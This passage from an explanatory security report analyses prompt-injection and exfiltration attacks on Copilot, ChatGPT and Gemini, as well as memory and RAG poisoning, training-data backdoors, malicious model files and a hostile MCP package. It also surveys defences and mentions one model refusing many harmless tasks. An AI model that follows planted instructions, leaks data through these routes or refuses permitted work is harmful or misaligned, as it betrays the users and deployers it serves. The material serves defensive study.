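OpenAI's next fix was stricter. According to *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, ChatGPT no longer opens a link from an email unless the link appears in a well-known public index or the user typed it into the chat. This rule is better because it limits where a request can go, not just how the address is written. It depends on attackers being unable to get useful pages of their own into the index.

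Both repairs affect only how data leaves. A stranger can still send an email, the agent still reads it with full access to the inbox, and the model may still follow instructions in it. Babo used the same entry point to make the theft continue across later conversations, which The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) attributes to malicious instructions saved in ChatGPT's memory. The attack could also take data from the victim's address book, as SecurityWeek reports, and Babo demonstrated a way for it to spread to further targets.

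The repairs are still useful, because if data can't leave, the theft fails whatever the model does. But the retailer also has to worry about a false refund, which involves no link, and a company that has blocked one way for data to leave knows little about the others.

### The Gemini calendar invitation

Google's assistant, Gemini, can read a user's calendar and add events to it. In January 2026, The Hacker News described a flaw that Liad Eliyahu and colleagues at Miggo Security had found in this feature. The attacker planted instructions in the description of a calendar invitation. When the user asked Gemini a harmless question, such as whether they had any meetings on Tuesday, Gemini read the invitation along with the rest of the calendar and followed the instructions. It summarised the user's private meetings, wrote the summary into the description of a new event, and gave the user an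 innocent answer.

In many company calendars, the attacker could see the new event and read the summary in it. Calendar's privacy settings failed to hide the owner's meetings from the attacker because Gemini was acting for the owner and could read everything the owner could.

The data left through an ordinary feature, the ability to write in a place that someone else can read. OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT would not have stopped this attack, because it didn't use a link or an image. Praetorian, another security firm that The Hacker News quotes, warns that any field, log, database entry or file a model can write to may become a way to leak data. The retailer's saved notes are safe in this respect as long as only staff can see them. If a developer later shows customers the notes on their account page, the note-saving tool could leak data even though the assistant hasn't changed.

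Google has fixed the flaw. The Hacker News doesn't describe the repair, and it mentions neither victims nor any search for them.

### ReLeak, Copilot again

The team that found EchoLeak joined Cato Networks when Cato bought Aim Security in September 2025. On 3 December 2026, the team published three more attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot in Simonovich's *ReLeak* (2026). This time the team used AI agents to write and test the malicious prompts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026).

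The first four stages look much like EchoLeak's. The attacker sends an email, which the employee doesn't have to open. Copilot reads it while handling a normal request and follows the instructions in it. Copilot can then retrieve any emails, documents or financial records that the employee has permission to see. Microsoft's classifiers for injected prompts failed again. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* reports that Copilot did not follow blunt commands but did follow instructions that the team made look like legitimate requests.

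Only the ways of getting the data out were new. In one attack, Copilot put the data in the address of an image, and Microsoft's search engine, Bing, fetched the image from the attacker's server. In another, Copilot put the data in a link inside a document it generated and saved. Microsoft's background software later opened the link, even if the employee had already closed the chat. The team reproduced this with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. The remaining attack used Copilot's code interpreter, a sealed-off environment where it runs small programs. According to Microsoft's documentation, this environment blocks outgoing network traffic, but the team's code sent data straight to an outside server.

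Microsoft has patched all three flaws, and Cato knew of no affected customers. The public vulnerability records for two of the flaws were still empty when Infosecurity Magazine wrote about them, so outsiders had to rely largely on Cato's account. Cato sells protection for AI systems, so it has an interest in concluding that Microsoft has made "too little progress" since EchoLeak.

The history of the Bing exit still supports that conclusion. Earlier in 2026, the security firm Varonis had reported SearchLeak, a Copilot attack that began with a click on a prepared link and also used Bing as the relay, as Clubic's *Comment Microsoft 365 Copilot a pu transformer Bing en relais d'exfiltration* explains. Microsoft repaired SearchLeak in early June, but Cato's team reported its own attacks between 29 July and 20 August, so the repair evidently didn't close every route through Bing. A list of permitted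 sites gives little protection if a site on it will fetch any address it receives.

SearchLeak also got past a safeguard that took effect too late. Copilot was supposed to wrap its output so that the browser would show it as plain text, but according to an article reposted on SoylentNews, it did this only after it had finished generating the answer. By then, the browser had already processed the image tag and sent the request.

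### What the records show about criminal use

The table lists two other Copilot flaws that Varonis found, both of which needed a click. Reprompt affected the consumer version. It worked partly because the safeguard against leaks covered only the first request, so an attacker could bypass it by asking Copilot to do everything twice. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* describes how CoSnitch combined a prepared link with instructions planted in Copilot's memory.

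| Flaw | What the victim did | Company informed | Repaired | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Asked Copilot about an everyday subject | January 2025 | May 2025 | Microsoft knows of none |
| ShadowLeak | Gave Deep Research a task in the inbox | June 2025 | August 2025 | No evidence of a campaign |
| Reprompt | Clicked a link | August 2025 | January 2026 | The Hacker News mentions none |
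| ZombieAgent | Asked ChatGPT to do something in Gmail | September 2025 | December 2025 | One unsupported claim |
| Gemini calendar flaw | Asked about the day's meetings | No date published by The Hacker News | By January 2026 | The Hacker News mentions none |
| SearchLeak | Clicked a link | No date given by Clubic | June 2026 | Varonis reports none |
| CoSnitch | Clicked a link | December 2025 | August 2026 | Varonis found no evidence of any |
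| ReLeak | Made an ordinary request to Copilot | July and August 2026 | September to November 2026 | Cato knows of none |

The dates for Reprompt come from The Next Web. OpenAI learned of ShadowLeak on 18 June, according to ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025).

All eight flaws are known from researchers' demonstrations, and none has a confirmed victim. A security firm's statement that it knows of no victims is limited evidence, because the firm can't see into other people's mailboxes. A statement from Microsoft or OpenAI is stronger evidence, because they can search their own logs, provided they kept the right records and knew what to search for. Victims would have trouble noticing an attack themselves. EchoLeak hid its source, and in ShadowLeak the data left from a server that the victim's employer can't monitor. The flaws also stayed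 open for weeks or months after the company heard of them, and in CoSnitch's case for about eight months. Someone else may have found one of them during that time or earlier.

The only claim that real thefts occurred is weak. OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, says that data was stolen before OpenAI fixed the vulnerability. The entry is marked as AI-generated, and the monitor carries a warning not to treat its contents as the OECD's official view. Infosecurity Magazine's account of the same research describes only demonstrations. My guess is that a summarising model turned "an attacker could steal" into "attackers stole", but I can't confirm this from the entry.

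Headlines can mislead in the same way. The full title of TechRadar's article on ReLeak, *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026), refers to a "campaign" that "looks to steal data from victims", but the hackers were Cato's researchers. Anyone who counts incidents from headlines or automated summaries, as the retailer might when assessing its own risk, will count some demonstrations as crimes.

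In at least one documented case outside a research project, a large company sent injected text to a live user's agent. In December 2026, a developer in China found that ordinary queries made through Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool were returning a long block of English text addressed to AI agents. The text included a request for the user's login name, the computer's public internet address, and the agent's task and instructions. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud admitted sending such text, called it a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse, and said it would stop.

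As far as the published material shows, the attack got no further than the trigger. The developer supplied nothing, there is no sign that any agent sent the data back, and another forum user could not reproduce the behaviour. The connection had a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's domain, but a certificate identifies the server and doesn't show that the text is safe to follow. The retailer's courier or payment company could also send instructions to the retailer's assistant over a connection with a valid certificate.

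None of this measures how often criminals use indirect injection. The eight flaws are known because researchers look for such flaws and publish them. Thieves don't publish their methods, and a quiet theft through an assistant may never be identified.

### The dispute over a cure

David C is pessimistic about a cure because of the history of SQL injection as well as the difference in mechanism. People first described SQL injection in the 1990s, attacks peaked around 2010, and developers adopted safer defaults only after a decade of breaches. SQL injection is now rare in websites. He fears a similar wave of breaches as companies put language models into most of their applications, but this time there may be no equivalent of the parameterised query for developers to adopt.

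The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has become more pessimistic about prompt injection. According to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025), the centre had said two years earlier that prompt injection might become the SQL injection of the future. The NCSC's David C now calls the comparison dangerous, because developers who believe it will look for the same kind of fix.

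*ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* makes the same comparison, but predicts that developers and attackers will go on fixing flaws and bypassing the fixes indefinitely, much as they have with SQL injection. The two accounts largely agree about language models but disagree about how well the software industry has dealt with SQL injection. Both can be right about SQL injection, because it persists where developers don't use parameterised queries.

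Ravia is more hopeful. He concedes that recognising an email like EchoLeak's as an attack is inherently difficult, but adds that it is "not completely unattainable". His model is the defence against stack overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory and overwrites the address it should return to. Compilers now place a known value, called a canary, in front of that address, and the program stops if the value has changed. The canary leaves the original bug in place but makes it much harder to exploit. Ravia wants a similar check for scope violations, one that runs with the application and detects when untrusted text is used to access trusted data, however an attacker words it. His firm says it has built such a guardrail, but he gives no test results.

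His analogy has a weak point. A canary is a fixed value, and the program can compare it exactly. A guardrail that has to judge what a piece of text is trying to do will probably make mistakes, and an attacker can keep trying. Suppose a filter catches 95% of injected emails. If each attempt had an independent chance, an attacker who sent 20 differently worded emails would get at least one through with probability

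1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Real attempts aren't independent, since a filter that catches one email will probably catch near copies too. But an attacker who can see which emails fail will improve the next one, and ReLeak used AI agents to do that work. A check outside the model that tracks where each piece of text came from, rather than judging its meaning, would avoid this problem. It would also resemble the exceptions that Pant and colleagues allow in their theorem more than it would resemble a filter.

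The steps that model suppliers have made public so far only reduce the risk. Microsoft has found that marking external text as data makes injection harder. David C cites this result with approval but warns against products that claim to stop injection. OpenAI restricted the links that ChatGPT may open. Meta made its Rule of Two provisional, leaving room for a solution without claiming that one exists.

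The dispute is partly about what "cure" means. If it means that a model of the present design never follows a planted instruction, the evidence favours David C. The same team attacked the same product through an email from a stranger in 2025 and again in 2026, after Microsoft had had more than a year to strengthen it. This is evidence about only one company, though a very well-resourced one. Much can be done if "cure" instead means that the application does little harm when the model follows such an instruction, but most of that work has to be done outside the model.

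David C suggests that deployers estimate the harm they have to plan for by asking what would happen if the attacker had direct access to the tools. In the retailer's case, a stranger could read every order, send emails from the support mailbox, and keep issuing refunds of up to €200 until somebody noticed. If the retailer can't accept that risk even after limiting the tools, David C would say that a language model may be the wrong choice for the job.

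## Attacks through stored data, models, tools and credentials

An email containing injected instructions usually does its damage in the conversation where the assistant reads it. An attacker who wants a longer-lasting effect has to change something the assistant keeps using, such as a passage in its index, a saved note, the model or a tool. Many of these come from suppliers, so the attacker may never need to contact the retailer.

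### Poisoned passages in the index

A handful of false passages can be enough for an attack, even with 40,000 manuals and a growing number of tickets in the index. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) showed this on much larger collections. It used models that are now old, such as GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2, but the attack worked for reasons that have little to do with the model.

Zou and colleagues assumed an attacker who could add texts to the database but could not read it or query the model. For each attack, the attacker chose a question and a false answer. A planted text had to rank among the passages closest to the question and make the model give the false answer. They therefore built each text by combining wording close to the question with a short passage stating the false answer.

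The researchers planted five texts for each of 100 questions, in databases of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. With PaLM 2, the system gave the attacker's answer to between 91% and 99% of the questions, depending on the database. On the smallest database, planted texts that combined the question with a false passage succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 69% for the false passage alone and 3% for the question alone. On one of the larger databases, however, the false passages alone succeeded 100% of the time, so an attacker doesn't always need to include the question.

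The size of the database hardly mattered, because the model receives only the texts that retrieval fetches. The system fetched the five closest texts, and the attacker had planted five. On the smallest database, about 96% of the fetched texts were planted, so the experiment provides little evidence of how a model would respond to one false passage among four true ones. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a later attack that used a single planted text per question and reportedly still outperformed earlier attacks.

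A filter that looks for injected prompts won't catch a false pressure limit, because the false limit contains no instruction. The attacker only needs to be able to write to the index. At the retailer, a supplier of manuals can do that, and so can any customer, because conversations become tickets. The false passage stays in the index until somebody deletes it. Staff could discover it by comparing the passages used to produce an answer with the manufacturer's current manual. They would also need to correct the source file, because rebuilding the index from an altered manual would bring the passage back.

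In a variant, the planted records stay dormant until a request contains a trigger phrase. Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentPoison*, attacked agents running on GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 this way. They assumed that the attacker could write to the agent's store and get the trigger into a request. They searched for a trigger that minimised

L_uni + λ L_cpt

where L_uni is minus the average distance between requests containing the trigger and the clusters of ordinary records, L_cpt is the average distance of those requests from their own centre, and λ sets the balance between the two. A good trigger moves requests far from everything else in the store and packs them close together. Retrieval then finds the planted records when the trigger is present and hardly ever otherwise. Two further constraints kept the trigger readable and made the harmful action likely.

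Chen and colleagues planted 20 poisoned records among about 23,000 for a driving agent, four among 10,000 for a question-answering agent, and two among about 700 for a health-records agent. Their abstract gives the poisoned share as below 0.1%, but it was nearly 0.3% for the health-records agent. The abstract also reports an average attack success rate above 80%, which matches the share of requests for which every retrieved record was planted (81%). The harmful result, such as a collision, followed in about 63% of tests. Accuracy on ordinary requests fell by less than one percentage point on average.

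Ordinary users would not type the trigger by accident, which limits the attack in many settings. This matters less at the retailer, because the attacker can email the trigger himself months after planting the record. Until then, tests with normal customer questions would not reveal the attack.

### Memory that an attacker can write to by talking

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) dropped the assumption that the attacker has write access in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*. In their attack, MINJA, the attacker is an ordinary user who sends requests and reads the replies.

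Many agents save each finished request with the reasoning used to answer it, and later retrieve similar records as worked examples. In the hospital version of MINJA, the attacker asks about one patient and adds a false explanation that leads the agent to another patient's data. The agent saves its reasoning, including the false link between the two patients, to memory. The attacker then repeats the request with less and less of the explanation, and the agent keeps reproducing the link because it copies its own earlier answers. Eventually the memory contains an innocent request paired with false reasoning. When someone makes a similar request about the first patient, the agent may use the second patient's data.

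Dong and colleagues tested this attack on a health-records agent, a shopping agent and a question-answering agent, each running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. On average, 98.2% of the injections produced the false reasoning, and the agents repeated it in response to 76.8% of the victims' later requests. The second figure ranged from 57% on one hospital dataset to 99% in the web shop.

The attack depends on users sharing a memory, and the memories in these tests were small. In the health and shopping tests, the attacker made 15 different requests, each repeated in shorter forms, and all other users together made 50. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of harmless requests from 25 to 100, the success rate on that hospital dataset fell from 69% to 31%, but it stayed above 80% in the other two settings. They suspect that the hospital requests are so short and alike that harmless records crowd out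 the planted ones. The retailer's order enquiries are also short and alike, so its 1,500 conversations a day would probably give them some protection, but less for a rare question about an old pump.

Giving each customer a separate memory blocks the simple version of the attack, but it doesn't help much if an attacker can write to another customer's notes by forging a sender address, as is possible at the retailer.

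Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flag malicious requests, and it did so unreliably. With a prompt written for this attack, it caught 131 of 135 malicious requests on the hospital dataset but none of the 135 in the web shop. With a general prompt, it caught 53 in the web shop, but it flagged 34 of 50 harmless requests on the hospital dataset. At that rate, the retailer's staff would have to read about 1,000 harmless emails a day.

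Current models are still vulnerable to memory poisoning. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured what happens after an agent reads one poisoned tool result. They appended the attack text to a tool result once, in the first session, and then gave the agent a series of ordinary tasks. Every later session began with a fresh context, so the text could act only through memory. They tested GPT-5.6 Luna with five open-source memory systems, first using a plain version of the text and then a version that another model had improved for each system through trial runs. The table shows the share of task series in which the agent did what the attacker wanted in at least one later session.

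| Memory system | Plain text | Improved text | Memory already holding about 50 harmless conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 46% | 71% | 31% |
| Graphiti | 25% | 30% | 13% |
| Letta | 17% | 51% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 15% | 40% | 22% |
| Memora | 39% | 67% | 45% |

The last column isn't directly comparable with the others because it comes from a different set of tasks, which mixed office work, travel, banking and chat. But even within these mixed tasks, the effect on individual tasks was weaker for every system with the earlier conversations than without them. Even for Memora, only about 5% of later tasks went wrong once the memory was full.

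The systems differed mostly in what happened after storage. Graphiti kept the plain text in 98% of runs but returned it in only a third of later tasks, because its search returns short facts rather than the full record. With Letta, earlier conversations apparently kept the planted text out of the part of memory that the agent sees in every session.

The session in which the poisoned text arrives may look normal, so checking only that session can miss most successful attacks. With the improved text, the agent using Graphiti did what the attacker wanted in the first session in 4% of the series and in a later session in 30%.

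Deleting the original entry may not be enough either. When an agent acts on a poisoned memory, it may save a record of what it did, and that record contains the instruction too. Yang and colleagues traced the source of the poison each time an agent retrieved it. For A-MEM with the improved text, 63% of those sessions involved at least one later copy, which would have remained if somebody had deleted only the original. The retailer would have to search every note written since the text arrived, or restore a copy of the memory saved before then.

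Attacks on assistants' memory have already happened outside the laboratory. Babo's ZombieAgent stored its instructions in ChatGPT's memory, and Yang and colleagues cite a February 2026 report by Microsoft's Defender researchers on people manipulating assistants' memory for profit.

### Backdoors planted in training data

An attacker can also try to change the model by planting documents in its training data. These documents can create a backdoor, which is a behaviour the model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. Researchers had generally assumed that the attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, which for a large model would be an unrealistic amount of text.

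In October 2025, a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute reported that the success of a poisoning attack depends far more on the number of poisoned documents than on their percentage of the training data (Souly, Rando and colleagues, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training data, meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. This backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250.

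The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and the standard amount of training data is about 20 tokens per parameter. For a model with N parameters, the poisoned share of the data was therefore

(250 × 1,680) / (20 × N)

The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. They still worked on the largest model, even though it had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

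The pretraining experiments taught models to produce gibberish, which is a nuisance, but they don't show that 250 documents could teach a model to leak customers' addresses when it sees a code word. Anthropic says nobody knows whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour, and that earlier work found backdoors in code or safety training harder to plant. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether such backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When they planted a different backdoor, which switched the model's output from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened it.

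They also assumed that the attacker's documents were already in the training set. Anthropic argues that getting them there was always the attacker's main difficulty, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

The fine-tuning experiments matter more to a deployer. Fine-tuning is extra training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests containing a trigger and refuse them otherwise. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They got the same result with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. If the retailer fine-tuned a model on its old tickets, customers would be writing its training data, and a large archive would do little to dilute poisoned tickets from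 a few determined customers.

This kind of backdoor is hard to notice because the model behaves normally without the trigger and does about as well as a clean model on standard tests. There is also no dependable way to remove it. If the retailer finds one in a model it fine-tuned, it is safer to discard that version, remove the suspect tickets, and fine-tune the original model again. If the backdoor is in a rented model, the retailer can only switch to another model.

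### Model files that run code, and what a signature proves

A model file should contain only numbers, but Python's pickle format, which is commonly used for models, also allows it to contain code. Pickle stores an object as instructions for rebuilding it, and those instructions can call any function on the machine. The code runs as the file loads, before anyone uses the model, and has all the access of the process that loads it. That might include the password to the order database.

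The retailer rents its main model but may well download a smaller one to turn its manuals into vectors for the index. An attacker who controls the download page or the publisher's account can replace the file. An unexpected network connection during loading would be one sign of tampering. Deleting the file afterwards isn't enough, because its code may already have installed something else. The retailer would have to rebuild the machine and replace every password the machine could read.

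Safetensors files are a safer format because they hold only numbers and a description of their layout. PyTorch, a widely used library for building models, has blocked most of pickle's function calls by default since version 2.6, released in January 2025. A few months later, its developers disclosed that attackers could bypass the same restriction in earlier versions. Some models also come with their own code, and a deployer who allows it to run again risks running an attacker's code, whatever format the numbers are in.

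Model signing deals with the separate problem of whether the files are the ones the publisher released. The publisher computes a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, and signs the list of hashes with a private key. The deployer recomputes the hashes and checks the signature with the matching public key. If the hashes match and the signature is valid, nobody has changed the files since the holder of that key signed them.

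A valid signature doesn't prove that the key's holder is honest or that nobody has stolen the key. It doesn't show that the files are safe to load, because a publisher can sign a pickle file like any other. It also doesn't show that the training data was clean. If somebody had planted 250 poisoned documents in the training data before training, the publisher would sign the backdoored model in good faith and every deployer's signature check would pass.

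### Tools that turn hostile

When the host connects to an MCP server, the server sends it a list of tools and their descriptions. The host puts these descriptions into the context so that the model can choose among the tools. A hostile description can therefore influence a conversation even if the model never calls that tool. In the retailer's case, the description of a parcel-tracking tool could lead the model to include a customer's address in every query to the courier.

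Reading the descriptions before connecting the server helps only until they change. If the server runs on the supplier's machines, the supplier can change both the descriptions and the behaviour at any time without the retailer installing anything. If the tool is a package on the retailer's own machines, it changes whenever a developer or an automated build fetches a newer version.

In September 2025, an impostor used a package update to steal email. Postmark, a company that delivers email for other businesses, warned its customers about postmark-mcp, a package on npm, the main public library of JavaScript software. The package let AI agents send email through Postmark's service, but Postmark had no connection with its developer. According to the company's notice, the impostor had built trust over 15 versions and then, in version 1.0.16, added a backdoor that sent a blind copy of emails to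 an outside server. Postmark advised users to remove the package, check their email logs and consider replacing any credentials they had sent by email in that period.

The attack did not require deceiving the model. The model asked the tool to send an email, and the tool sent it and returned an accurate confirmation, but also copied the email to a hidden recipient. The first version of the package was harmless, so even a line-by-line review of it would have found nothing wrong. Comparing the two versions would have revealed the change, as would a mail log that listed the hidden recipient. Removing the package stopped further copies, but nobody could recall those already sent.

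Attacks on package libraries can be much broader than this. One campaign hit 34 packages across three public libraries, according to a May 2026 report by the security firm Socket, cited by Yang and colleagues.

### The Salesloft Drift thefts

Drift, a product of the sales-software company Salesloft, includes an AI chat agent that companies connect to their customer records. The agent needs OAuth tokens, which are strings that let one application act on an account in another without the account's password. A refresh token can obtain new tokens when old ones expire. Anyone who copies a token can generally use it until it expires or somebody revokes it.

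Salesloft confirmed that intruders had got into its development platform between March and June 2025 and stolen the tokens that connected Drift to other applications, according to McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in its advisory that the thieves used the tokens from 8 August to at least 18 August to export large volumes of data from companies' Salesforce accounts, which hold customer records. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

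The thieves used the access that customers had given Drift's chat agent. The published accounts contain no sign that anyone attacked Drift's model. Even a perfect defence against prompt injection would have made no difference, because the thieves never needed to talk to the agent.

The thieves were looking for more access. ThaiCERT's *UNC6395 Targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth Token Theft Campaign* (2025) lists support cases among the records they took and keys to cloud services among what they sought. People paste passwords into support requests, so the retailer's tickets probably contain some. The thieves also deleted their query jobs, the records of the searches they had run, to make detection harder. A company that checked only its list of recent jobs could have found nothing wrong. Access logs kept elsewhere, or an alert on unusually large exports, would have been more likely to expose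 them.

Decipher's *UNC6395 Expands Data Theft Campaign to Email OAuth Tokens* (2025) reports that the theft then spread to tokens for other services connected to Drift, including email. Google advised customers to treat all of those tokens as compromised, replace them, and search every connected system for signs of intrusion. Salesforce and Salesloft revoked Drift's access and removed the app from Salesforce's marketplace, according to Çelebi's *Google warns UNC6395 stole data via Salesforce integrations* (2025). Revoking a token ends its use, but any password the thieves had found in the exported data kept working until its owner changed it.

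The retailer is in the same position with every supplier that holds one of its tokens. It can decide what each token permits and keep a list of where to revoke it, even though it can't inspect the supplier's development platform.

### Checklist for admitting a model, dataset or tool

Someone other than the developer who wants the component should go through this list before the component handles real customers' data, and again at each update.

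1. **Origin.** Find the download link or server address on the supplier's own website. A familiar name in a public library proves nothing.
2. **Version.** Fix the exact version, record its hash, and turn off automatic updates. For a tool on the supplier's machines, ask how the supplier announces changes.
3. **Signature.** If the supplier signs its releases, verify the signature and check that the signer is the one you expected.
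4. **Model files.** Accept formats that hold only numbers. If a model needs its own code, have somebody read the code, and load the model first on a machine with no passwords and no network connection.
5. **Datasets and index sources.** Write down who could have written each part, including customers. Work out how many entries one outsider could contribute, and keep a dated copy from before each large addition.
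6. **Memory.** Establish whether users share it, what proves a user's identity before the agent saves a note, and whether staff can find and delete every entry written after a given date.
7. **Tool descriptions.** Read each one as if it were an addition to the system prompt. Save the text, and block the tool if a later version differs until somebody has read the change.
8. **Tool behaviour.** Run the tool with invented data and record every address it contacts and every recipient it writes to. Compare the results after each update.
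9. **Credentials.** Give the component its own token with the fewest permissions that work and an expiry date. Note where to revoke it and who may do so at a weekend.
10. **Known answers.** Keep a set of questions with verified answers, such as the pressure limits of the best-selling pumps, and run it before and after the change. A pass doesn't rule out a backdoor with a trigger.
11. **Way back.** Keep the previous version, and time how long it takes to return to it.
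12. **Owner.** Name the person who receives the supplier's security notices and has the authority to switch the component off.

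## How to limit what a compromised component can do

Defences against prompt injection vary in how much they depend on a model judging text correctly. A model trained to ignore instructions in emails has to recognise them every time, whereas a database that blocks access to other customers' orders still works when the model follows a malicious email. Most applications use some of both, but only restrictions outside the model cap the possible loss.

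### Training, marking and filtering

Model providers train their models to rank the developer's instructions above text from emails and tools. A deployer has to do little more than choose a recent model to get this protection, and it works well against familiar attacks. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 simulated attacks on each of five models with no other defence. The attacks succeeded 36% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. They warn that this result doesn't show GPT-5.5 is immune, because their attacks were a fixed set, and testers who adapt their attacks have got through every leading model they tried. A cautious model may also refuse harmless tasks, as Fable 5 did with 52 of 97 in the same tests, perhaps because it associated the test environment with attacks.

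Marking untrusted text is nearly as easy. The application puts special delimiters around the text, or encodes it, and the system prompt includes an instruction to treat it as data. Marking works only if the model follows that instruction, which is doubtful given how little the role tags mattered in Ye and colleagues' experiment.

Filters, such as the classifiers that the Copilot attacks evaded, do some of the judging in place of the main model, but they can also be wrong. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office and banking tasks with planted attacks. With two of the filters, PIGuard and ProtectAI, agents completed a quarter to a half fewer ordinary tasks, because the filters removed harmless text the agents needed.

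*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), the best-known test of these defences, tried 12 published defences against attacks adapted to each one. The attacks got past all 12, with success rates above 90% for most, although the original evaluations of most of the defences had reported rates near zero. (Some of the 12 guard against users who coax forbidden answers out of a model, rather than against injection.) One method of marking text let through about 1% of a fixed set of attacks but more than 95% of the adapted ones. For a model trained to resist injection, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. The adapted attacks got past three of the four filters more than 90% of the time, and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time.

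Nasr and colleagues tested under conditions that favored the attacker, as is normal in security research. They had a lot of computing power and could see the confidence scores of the filters they attacked. Someone attacking the retailer would see only whether the refund arrived.

Defenders usually reply that filters still make attacks harder. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) had made this point four months earlier in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, writing that an attacker now has to deceive two models, although this guarantees nothing. Nasr and colleagues agree that filters stop some unsophisticated attacks. Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich is an author of both papers, so the two camps overlap.

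Ma and colleagues' results give some idea of how much more effort an attacker needs to get past a filter. Their attacker learned only whether each attempt had worked and had six rounds to improve it. It succeeded 52% of the time against an undefended agent running on GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly weak model, and 33%, 28% and 15% of the time against the same agent with three different filters. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about two emails on average without a filter and between three and seven with one. The increase is real but would not deter a thief who can send emails for free. The retailer may still want a filter if it doesn't block too much legitimate mail, but any estimate of the largest loss should assume that the filter fails.

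### Asking a person to confirm

Confirmation moves the final decision from the model to a member of staff. It can stop a false refund that every automatic check has missed, but it takes staff time and delays honest customers. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider it effective in theory but warn that tired or overloaded people will approve unsafe actions.

A little arithmetic shows how habit ruins the check. Let *a* be the share of requests that the reviewer really reads, and *c* the chance that the reviewer recognises a false request on reading it. The share of false requests that get through is

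1 − a × c

Suppose 50 of the 60 large refunds from the retailer's bad weekend were false, and a careful reader recognises nine false requests in ten. If the reviewer reads them all, about five false requests get through and cost €1,000. After two months in which almost every request was honest, the same reviewer may be reading one in ten and clicking "approve" on the rest. Then 91% of the false requests get through, at a cost of about €9,100, and every one is recorded as approved by a person. These rates are invented, but something like this can happen even if the reviewer isn't lazy, because approving without reading was the right answer nearly every time.

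Approving every reply is harder at high volume. If staff spent 30 seconds on each of 1,500 replies a day, the work would take twelve and a half hours.

Even an attentive reviewer can only judge what is on the screen. If the screen shows the model's summary ("seal cracked on arrival, customer polite"), the reviewer is checking text that the attacker may have controlled. The screen should instead show the customer's original words next to facts from the order database, such as the price paid, the delivery date and earlier refunds. Even then, the reviewer can't see everything, because stolen data can be hidden in an email as characters that don't print.

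The usual remedy is to ask for approval less often. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) proposes three tiers. Reading open data needs no confirmation, changes within the user's own files need light confirmation if they involve untrusted text, and payments or outgoing emails need strong approval. The retailer could ask staff to approve only refunds above €50. It could also slip a known false request into the queue each week and count how often somebody catches it, which would replace the invented values of *a* and *c* with a measurement.

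### Restricting permissions and connections

A permission, like the €200 limit on refunds, still holds after every judgement has gone wrong. Meta's Rule of Two is a rough guide to which combinations of powers to take away. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank what the field should work on, and permission frameworks for AI agents came third in importance. (One of the authors co-founded a company that sells tools for overseeing agents, as the paper discloses.)

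An application is safer if it sets the model's permissions before the model reads any untrusted text. If the model can request wider access partway through a task, an email containing injected instructions can make it do so. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a coding agent whose software sets permissions before that point, based on a trusted policy, then checks them at each action.

Ma and colleagues tested a system of this general kind, Progent, which restricts an agent's tool calls to those that the user's request seems to need. On GPT-4o-mini, their adaptive attacks succeeded 7.7% of the time against Progent, compared with 52% with no defence. Progent reduced the share of tasks completed by at most seven percentage points, a much better trade-off than the filters offered.

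Outbound connections need to be limited in the same way. The Copilot attacks sent data out through approved sites, so a tool that doesn't accept an address is safer than one that checks the address.

Restricting an agent's permissions does not prevent misuse of the ones it keeps. An agent that is allowed to issue refunds, for example, can still give one to a customer who lies. Tight permissions also make an agent less useful, and somebody has to keep them up to date as the business changes.

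### CaMeL, step by step

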